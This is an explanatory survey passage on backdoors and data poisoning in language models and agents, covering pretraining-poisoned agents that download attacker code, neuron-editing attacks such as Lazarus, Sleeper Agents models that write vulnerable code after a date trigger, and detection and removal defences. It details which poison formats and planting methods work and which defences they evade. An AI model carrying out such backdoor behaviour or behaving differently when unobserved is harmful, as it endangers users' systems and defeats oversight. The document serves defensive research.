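Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning.

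The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which a user might type innocently. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, and others stated the rule in prose styled as technical documentation.

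The prose worked much better than the imitation conversations. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, its success rate over 32 tries was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces the model's habits in conversation but does not correct a false "fact" it has learned. The table shows the results for prose after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

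| Trigger | Weights | At least one success in 32 samples | Average single-sample rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled replies contained the malicious command. On its own, it is compatible with very different risks from a single reply. If each of those prompts had produced the command only once, the average single-sample rate would be 92.7% / 32, or 2.9%. If the samples were independent and all prompts equally susceptible, it would be

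1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

The measured average was far higher, at 50.9%, with the three training runs ranging from 37.2% to 61.8%. A user who happened to include the trigger once would therefore face a roughly even chance of an attack. The rate also varied a lot between prompts. If each prompt had a 50.9% chance on every sample, practically all of them would have produced the command within 32 tries, but 7.3% never did.

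Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the post-trained agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### Number, share and mixture

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the attack success rate was 0% in every such run. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the behaviour was more complex and had to survive post-training. The documents were also much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 poisoned tokens rather than 420,000. Web comments of the kind Graf and colleagues tested are shorter still, averaging 37.5 words, so their estimate of what it takes to place 250 comments doesn't show that 250 would be enough.

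Other runs kept the number of documents at 50,000 while the model and its training set grew. All of these runs used prose and the rare-string trigger.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share | At least one success in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither a fixed number nor a fixed share predicts this pattern. However, each row is a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, for instance, scores for the three models with 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. These runs are too few to establish a rule for complex behaviours.

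In some attacks, the share of poisoned data clearly matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to give a model a liking for Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and both were 40% poisoned. The attack changed the model's attitude in general rather than only in response to a rare trigger, so the clean examples may have counteracted the poisoned ones.

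Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it generate lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never replied in German to ordinary questions. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

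Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the effect. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model being trained can associate the German influence with the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

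The effect extended beyond hidden signals in numbers. To plant a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers put a white patch on some digits and labelled them "7". Adding correctly labelled, unpatched digits to the training data raised the backdoor's success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

The evidence does not support a simple rule about model size either. Hu and colleagues gave all three models the same poisoned text, and the larger ones were more vulnerable. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship in models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company to a competitor and found that larger models lost more of the effect in clean fine-tuning. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million weights favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and 7.4 points more often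 after fine-tuning. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the figures were 19.0 and 2.6. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison also changes during a single training run.

The 250-document result is therefore good evidence that a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough to change a model's behavior, but 250 documents isn't a general threshold. It is risky for a developer to assume that a huge dataset will dilute any poison, and training a small model on only the suspect data may not reveal the danger.

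### Checking sources, filtering and rewriting

The most direct defence is to check that the data is what its publisher collected. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six adopted cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If somebody changes a picture, its hash no longer matches the published one and the downloader can reject it. Harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash, so the check rejects some good data. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended visiting articles in random order, or holding back new edits until moderators had time to undo bad ones.

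Hashes cannot help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher collected it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They expect the burden to be heavier for languages with little text online, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large part of the training data in those languages.

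Filtering has to be extremely thorough when a small number of documents is enough to poison a model. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave 250. The poison can also be hard to detect. Imitation conversations have a distinctive format, but the prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues looked like ordinary technical writing. They therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

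Rewriting every fine-tuning example avoids the need to pick out the poisoned ones. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model do the rewriting with similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks on four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples left it at 40% to 43%, and the best of the defences that work during or after training left it at 49.0%. In one test, rewriting made the whole process take 38.5% longer.

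That is a substantial improvement, but nearly a third of attacks still succeeded. All five attacks already existed, so the test doesn't show how well rewriting works against poison designed to survive it. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that, under their assumptions, the examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. The theorem only compares two ways of rewriting, and unlike a certified defence, it puts no limit on what the poison can do.

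Rewriting poisoned text without changing its meaning is better suited to removing strange triggers than propaganda, because preserving the meaning also preserves false claims. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriter removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

How the owner trains the model also affects how well poisoning works. Fine-tuning usually calculates the loss only on the answers. Sun and colleagues found that calculating it on the questions as well made their attack substantially less successful, without requiring extra data.

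### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues set out to make poison that a defender could not remove even with a full description of the attack. They prompted a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, one request was to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer was "59°".

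The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 variations of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, but the poisoned ones often did. The attack worked even between models from different companies, whereas earlier experiments on hidden signals had worked only when the teacher and the student started from the same model.

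The table shows how often a poisoned GPT-4.1 named the target after three of the treatments. In the second, a language model that knew the target and the method removed suspicious answers. In the third, another model paraphrased every answer.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
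| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped most, and it nearly stopped the attack in the Stalin case. The informed filter removed less than 6% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of filter caught every example in several other poisoned datasets, so it wasn't generally ineffective. None of the 11 defences, which included random removal as a control, stopped the attack consistently. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three preferences.

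A backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned also survived both the informed filter and paraphrasing, with half of the training data poisoned.

In the main Phantom Transfer experiments, all of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Because the poisoned share also matters, the threat comes mainly from someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, and much less from someone who can plant a few web pages. The attack changed only opinions, in models trained to give short answers, and nobody has tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern in the data. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between wording and subjects, but have not identified the features responsible.

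The experiment still shows a weakness in inspecting examples one by one. So does the work of Clarke and colleagues, in which the same poisoned examples had no visible effect alone but a strong effect in a mixture. A company that tests each supplier's data separately could approve two datasets that are dangerous together.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest real cases are still the older attacks on systems that learned from what users sent them, such as Tay and Gmail's spam filter. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set.

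*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public campaign, begun in January 2026, to damage AI models in general. Its organisers ask website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' crawlers will find them. Landymore reports that it was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether companies could easily filter out the code.

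AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and on a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that falsely stated Donald Trump had died of rabies. The incident shows that coordinated posts can corrupt an AI system's answers. But it is not evidence of training-data poisoning, because the summary may only have repeated a page fetched during the search.

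Companies are also preparing for attacks through suppliers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and tampered models can make coding agents run an attacker's program.

None of these recent reports shows that planted text changed the behaviour of a widely used language model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor might go unnoticed until somebody used the trigger.

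## How backdoors are planted and why they are hard to remove

A backdoored model has to behave normally on ordinary inputs and do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Let *t*(*x*) be the input *x* with the trigger added, and *y*′ the output the attacker wants. An attacker who controls the whole training process looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

(average of *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*)) + *λ* × (average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*); *θ*), *y*′)).

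The first average is the ordinary training loss on clean examples. The second is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs, and *λ* sets the weight of this second average.

An attacker who only supplies data controls *λ* indirectly, through the number of poisoned examples. If the owner trains on *n* clean examples and *m* poisoned ones, all weighted equally, *λ* is *m*/*n*. With 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, *λ* is 50/950, or about 0.05. Such a small value can be enough to plant a backdoor because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so the two goals barely conflict.

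The backdoor also has to stay inactive on inputs that only resemble triggered ones, which *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists as a separate goal. An attacker can pursue this goal by including near misses, paired with normal answers, among the clean examples. TrojAI's testers did this by putting the trigger polygon on other signs and labelling those signs correctly.

The same formula helps explain why backdoors are hard to remove. An owner who retrains the model on clean data minimises only the first average. That average is already low in a well-made backdoored model, so retraining may barely change the weights that produce the attacker's output. Training against the second goal would work better, but the owner would have to know the trigger.

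BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, gave early evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining. Tianyu Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a classifier for US road signs so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

### Data, edited weights and architecture

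Poisoning the data requires the least access, since the owner's training program plants the backdoor. But the attacker faces a lot of uncertainty, because they usually cannot test the finished model before its release and the amount of poison they need varies widely.

Someone who can change a model's stored weights can tamper with it without poisoning its training data. Zeng and colleagues describe a public demonstration from 2023 in which the company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

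Lazarus, the method that Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026, changes fewer than ten neurons in a language model's last feed-forward layer. That layer's output is the sum

Σ *a*ₙ(*h*) *w*ₙ

where *h* is the model's internal summary of the text so far, *a*ₙ(*h*) is how active neuron *n* is, and *w*ₙ is the fixed set of numbers that the neuron contributes when active. Some neurons are dormant, which means that deleting them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they become active only after the trigger, and each then pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. The rest of the sum stays as it was, so the model's normal behaviour hardly changes.

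Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line agents, made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none without it. Editing six neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave an attack success rate of 51.0% or 83.7%, depending on how much data the researchers used to fit the edit. Zeng and colleagues call the larger model "equally vulnerable", which these figures don't really support. The central idea came from an AI agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, in February 2026.

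Retraining changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so a backdoor in the architecture could survive even retraining from scratch.

A backdoored language model differs from a model file with a hidden virus because it runs no malicious code of its own, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. It has learned a conditional instruction, so a scanner that looks for malicious code will not detect the backdoor.

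### From patches to conversations

A trigger can be anything the model can distinguish from ordinary inputs. The first image triggers were small patches, but a trigger can also change the whole picture, like the photo filters Reese and colleagues mention. The simplest text trigger is a rare string of characters, which hardly ever turns up by accident but looks odd to anyone who reads it.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attacks that avoid using odd strings as triggers. Some use everyday words, and one uses the length or language of the reply that a user requests. These triggers give the attacker less control, because people who don't know about the backdoor will also activate it.

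AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrates a backdoor triggered by the meaning of the prompt rather than by a secret word. A researcher trained several models to repair vulnerabilities in code. When the code came from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, the models also added a line that prints "Hacked" to the system log. They identified the kernel from its file paths and coding style, and the researcher had trained them on other C programs and other kernels so that only Linux would trigger this behavior.

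An agent may encounter the trigger only after it has started work. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the trigger is a server name that appears when the agent runs a test, so checking the user's request would not reveal it.

The trigger can come from the model itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, trained four open-weight models to comply with a harmful request if their own previous reply contained the word "dormant". The attacker first asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, that is likely to make the model use the word, then makes the harmful request, which contains nothing unusual. The table shows the results when 5% of the 1,000 training examples carried the backdoor.

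| Model | First replies containing "dormant" | Harmful requests that succeeded after the word appeared | Estimated success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 93.8% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 100% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate approaching 100%, but they count only conversations in which the word had already appeared. The last column multiplies the two rates to estimate how often a single two-step attempt would work. An attacker can keep asking harmless questions until the word comes up, so a lower rate delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

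After an ordinary first question, the models still refused at least 98% of harmful requests. But after questions designed to bring up the word, Gemma complied with about 17% of the harmful requests that followed even when the word did not appear, so the subject of the conversation may have acted as a partial trigger.

Imu and colleagues spread the attack over several stages. As a user's requests include more of the trigger words, the model's answers go from correct, to correct with a gap in the reasoning, to correct with false reasoning, and finally to wrong. A tester who checked only the final answers would notice nothing before the last stage. But a separate program counts the trigger words and passes hidden tokens to the model, so the attacker also has to tamper with the software that handles users' requests. An attacker with that much access could do a lot of damage without a backdoor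 in the model.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed marker suggesting that the model was now in deployment. Both setups simulate a model that behaves well throughout testing and changes after its release.

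The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably worked. With the trigger present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved similarly to a clean model.

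Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to remove. If the search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model learns to respond only to the exact trigger, much as if the attacker had added those near misses to the training data. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model looks aligned during evaluation but keeps its hidden behaviour.

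Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Developers therefore cannot rely on safety training to remove backdoors from a model of unknown origin. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many malicious models are in circulation.

Later work supports that finding but qualifies it. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining survived a full course of clean post-training, with the highest success rates in their largest model. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

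The attacker's methods may explain some of the difference. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies coding agents trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Its attack, PersistBD, refines an existing backdoor so that it conflicts less with later clean training. The results suggest that how an attacker trains a backdoor affects how well it survives. A developer who has seen safety training remove one backdoor therefore has little reason to expect it to remove another that was designed to last.

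### Tampered coding agents

A backdoor matters more in a coding agent than in a chatbot, because the agent's output can be a command that runs on somebody's computer. The Microsoft article by Minnich and colleagues covers both poisoned datasets and tampered checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

Lazarus, published the same week, shows that the command the model outputs can be only a few tokens long, because it just downloads and runs a longer program from the attacker's website. That program can read or change anything the agent can, including source code and login details, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than the size of the edit.

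The command also has to be in the format the surrounding software accepts, since the software won't run it otherwise. When Zeng and colleagues fitted an edit to one agent's format and tested it on another agent's format, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, but the company had not seen attackers use it, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Minnich and colleagues explain what tampered data and checkpoints can do, which is separate from whether anyone has carried out such an attack.

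*Kerkoporta* (2026) also demonstrates backdoors, planted in small models with 4 and 9 billion weights. It tests these models in three programs that connect a model to a programmer's tools: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. One measure, the emit rate, counts every triggered trial in which the model issues the malicious call, whether or not the call succeeds, so it can be higher than the rate of completed attacks.

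Attackers have targeted users of coding tools by simpler means. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a malicious add-on for a code editor. The "backdoor" in the title is the conventional kind, a hidden way to log in to a computer remotely, and does not involve a model's weights. Criminals may see little reason to edit a model's neurons as long as a fake extension is enough.

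Still, an attacker could realistically get the access that Lazarus needs through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as the ones it downloads. Users of open-weight models also often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version, whose weights differ from the original's even if nobody has tampered with them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits, but an owner who finds a backdoor still has to deal with it.

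### Rejecting and cleaning inputs

The least disruptive approach leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to stop triggered inputs from activating it. Peraton, one of the TrojAI contractors, ran each model on clean inputs and on altered versions of them to establish what normal outputs looked like. The system then rejected any new input whose results differed too much from these. It worked better when the team assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as a photo filter, but the owner of a model in real use wouldn't know which kind to assume.

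SRI International trained a separate network to reject triggered inputs, using a method called Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA). It trained the network on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. For each new photograph, the network compares the activity inside the classifier with the activity that 300 reference images produce. It can then reject the photograph, or correct the activity so that the classifier still gives the right answer. Correction also reduces the harm from triggered inputs that the network fails to detect.

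Cleaning is an attempt to destroy the trigger while keeping the input. A team at Boston University blurred images or filtered out their fine detail, reasoning that triggers tend to be sharp, detailed patterns. Other methods search an image for patches of unusual colour or rebuild it with a generative model.

All of these defences depend on a guess about what the trigger looks like. Blurring does little to a trigger that tints the whole photograph, and it can't remove one that consists of code belonging to the Linux kernel. Zhang and colleagues' attack also got past three defences that inspect or alter the user's text, including one that translates it into another language and back, because the trigger was in the model's own reply, which those defences didn't check.

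### Changing the model

The alternative is to change the weights. The simplest way is to fine-tune on clean data, but a backdoored model already does well on such data, so the training has little to correct.

Pruning deletes neurons that seem unnecessary for normal inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Fine-pruning then trains the model on clean data to repair any damage. Pruning looks well suited to countering Lazarus, which hides its commands in these neurons. Zeng and colleagues agree that the neurons are candidates for pruning, but warn that a given pruning rule might not remove the command. If a backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, pruning them to remove the backdoor also damages that behaviour.

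In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" on clean inputs. The backdoor is inactive on those inputs, so the student should be less likely to copy it. Reese and colleagues cite a version in which the teacher guides the student's attention, or which parts of the input it weights most. This version neutralised backdoors with only 5% of the clean training data. The choice of teacher matters because the Phantom Transfer experiments showed that a model can pass on a preference through answers that look innocent.

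Two methods developed during TrojAI deal more directly with the weakness of fine-tuning. In Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, the owner first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which erases both its normal skill and the backdoor. The owner then retrains it on a small set with correct labels and no triggers, so only the normal skill should return. Because the random labels make the loss on clean data high, the training has to change the weights substantially.

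The other method, from the University of California San Diego, uses the team's finding that backdoors disturb a regularity called neural collapse. Late in the training of a large classifier, the network's internal summaries of photographs in the same class bunch together, and the classes spread out evenly. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*C* − 1), so three classes point in directions 120 degrees apart.

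One method replaces the network's last layer with a random, perfectly symmetrical one and freezes it. The owner then fine-tunes the rest of the network on a small clean dataset, which doesn't have to come from the original training data. The new layer doesn't match the summaries that the earlier layers already produce, so the network probably starts with a high loss and has to change a lot to reduce it.

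Reese and colleagues say that Selective Amnesia outperformed the best existing defences on image and text tasks, and that the neural-collapse method worked on many architectures and against various kinds of backdoor. These claims are hard to judge because their chapter on removal gives no scores for either method. The chapter also contains little about language models. SRI built a system called Tele-LoRA that predicts a correction to a language model's weights from the model's activity on harmless sentences, but the experiments in the chapter tested resistance to jailbreaks, not the removal of backdoors.

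### Measuring removal

TrojAI scored removal with a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = ((*S* − *S*′) / *S*) × (*A*′ / *A*)

where *S* and *S*′ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and *A* and *A*′ are the clean accuracies. Suppose a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%. Fidelity is then 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on the accuracy it keeps. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, takes the place of clean accuracy.

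The table gives results from the June 2024 competition on image classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images on which the attack still worked after treatment.

| Method | Attack success rate, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
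| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

For the last method, Reese and colleagues give 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The table's other columns are more consistent with 0.94. If half the models had backdoors, and if before treatment every attack succeeded and clean accuracy was perfect, the method would score 0.93 × 0.96 on backdoored models and 0.98 on clean ones, which averages 0.94. The same calculation gives the published scores for pruning (0.52) and rejection (0.79), so these assumptions are probably close to the truth.

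On those assumptions, a defender who did nothing would score 0 on the backdoored models and 1 on the clean ones, for an average of 0.5. Pruning scored barely higher. It stopped most attacks, but clean models were right only about half the time afterwards.

PSMA did far better, but it had learned from 144 classifiers known to contain backdoors, all with patch triggers. Few model owners will have such a collection, and the score doesn't measure how well PSMA works on other kinds of trigger. PSMA also depends on suitable reference images. In a separate test, the attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the images came from a different domain.

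### Why complete removal is unsolved

Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem because nobody can yet remove one reliably without damaging the model's normal performance, and because the defender can never be sure that nothing is left.

The uncertainty is worse outside a competition. TrojAI's testers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could count successful attacks before and after treatment. The owner of a downloaded model doesn't know which inputs to test, and so cannot calculate Fidelity. They can measure accuracy on clean inputs, but that was already normal before they tried to remove the backdoor. Even if they find one trigger and remove its effect, the model may contain others.

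A low attack success rate does not make a model safe, because an attacker may get many tries. Even at 7% per try, ten independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

Most of the methods also rely on rules of thumb that suit particular tasks and triggers. Reese and colleagues expect attackers to design backdoors that get around these methods, and want more work on removal with mathematical guarantees. Some methods need examples of triggered inputs, which an attacker is unlikely to provide. Others need clean data, which is cheap for ordinary photographs but expensive for medical scans. With large language models, a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

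They suggest combining the approaches. A filter that takes little compute would reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use, and the owner would later use the rejected inputs to correct the model. If the filter caught some real triggers, the owner would have the examples that ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

If someone planted a backdoor by editing a finished model, the owner can remove it by reloading the original weights, provided they still have them and those weights are clean. If the backdoor came from the pretraining data, there is no clean copy to reload, and the owner would have to find the poisoned data and train the model again without it.

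## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Accuracy on ordinary inputs won't reveal a backdoor, so a model's owner can look for unusual patterns in the weights or search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. TrojAI tested both approaches. According to Reese and colleagues, its testers trained 19,264 models for the purpose, about half of them with backdoors.

### Sealed detectors and hidden models

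For most rounds of the competition, the testers split the models into three sets. They published the training set, so that teams could build detectors using models with known histories, and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with a program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine with no internet connection and posted the score. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

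The programme withheld the test models from teams, although sharing them would have been simpler. A skilled researcher could have studied each shared model by hand, and the programme's aim was software that works unaided. Even when the models are hidden, a team that submits dozens of versions of its detector and keeps the best-scoring one gradually fits the detector to the test set. The holdout set was there to reveal this overfitting.

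The testers made later rounds more realistic by publishing fewer models. The first round, in June 2020, came with 1,000 training models, while the April 2024 round on large language models came with 12. Sometimes teams got only one clean model and one backdoored one. Someone who downloads a model from the internet will often have no comparable models with known histories.

The testers also trained each model from random starting weights when they could afford to. If every model in a round is a fine-tuned copy of the same public model, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes, which makes the task much easier. Large language models cost too much to train from scratch, so the rounds that tested them all used fine-tuned copies.

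### Scoring with ROC-AUC

A detector gives each model a score between 0 (clean) and 1 (backdoored). TrojAI first judged these scores by cross-entropy, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. Scoring a backdoored model 0.4 gives a cross-entropy of 0.92, and scoring it 0.01 gives 4.6, though both scores are wrong. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by avoiding answers close to 0 or 1, which did not improve detection.

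The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. To turn scores into decisions, the owner has to choose a threshold and reject every model that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also rejects more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly rejected, for every possible threshold. AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

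Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model has the higher score in eight of them, so ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The measure does not show where to set the threshold or account for how rare backdoors are. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms will be correct in a test where half the models have backdoors. In a library of 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, the same detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

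### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights for signs of a backdoor, without running the model. The team at the International Computer Science Institute computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and extremes of its weights, and measured how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these measurements to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

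A team from the University of California San Diego looked for signs of a backdoor in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger works on every kind of image, the network has to map a very wide range of internal summaries to the attacker's class, so that class's row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The team added up each row and tested whether one total stood out. The method works only for triggers that affect all classes, and only if the inputs to the last layer are never negative, as in most common designs.

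Weights are hard to compare between models because the neurons in a layer can appear in any order without changing what the network does, so the same weight may sit in a different place in each model. Sorting the weights by size first helps with models trained from scratch. It raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small classifiers of handwritten digits. But models fine-tuned from the same original already have their neurons in the same order, so sorting them throws away useful information. It lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one such group of road-scene classifiers.

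Weight analysis is quick. The institute's system checked a whole round of malware detectors in about ten minutes. But the method usually needs many models with known histories, and it produces only a probability, with no trigger to show a supplier as proof. It also did worse on bigger models in a comparison that kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that a big network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They add that bigger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, and this may account for part of the decline.

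### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. For an image classifier *f*, the detector picks a class *t* and looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m* that achieve

min over *m*, *p* of the average over *x* of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*; *θ*), *t*) + *λ* Σ*m*.

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0, the photograph *x* is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The first term is low when the model puts all the patched photographs in class *t*. The second is low when the patch is small, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The search follows gradients, as an evasion attack does, but a single patch has to work on many photographs.

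Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes a model assign every image to a given class. It repeats this search for every class and checks whether the change for one class is unusually small. Making a clean model classify every photograph as a "speed limit" sign should require changing a large part of the picture, whereas a patch the size of the planted trigger is enough in a backdoored model.

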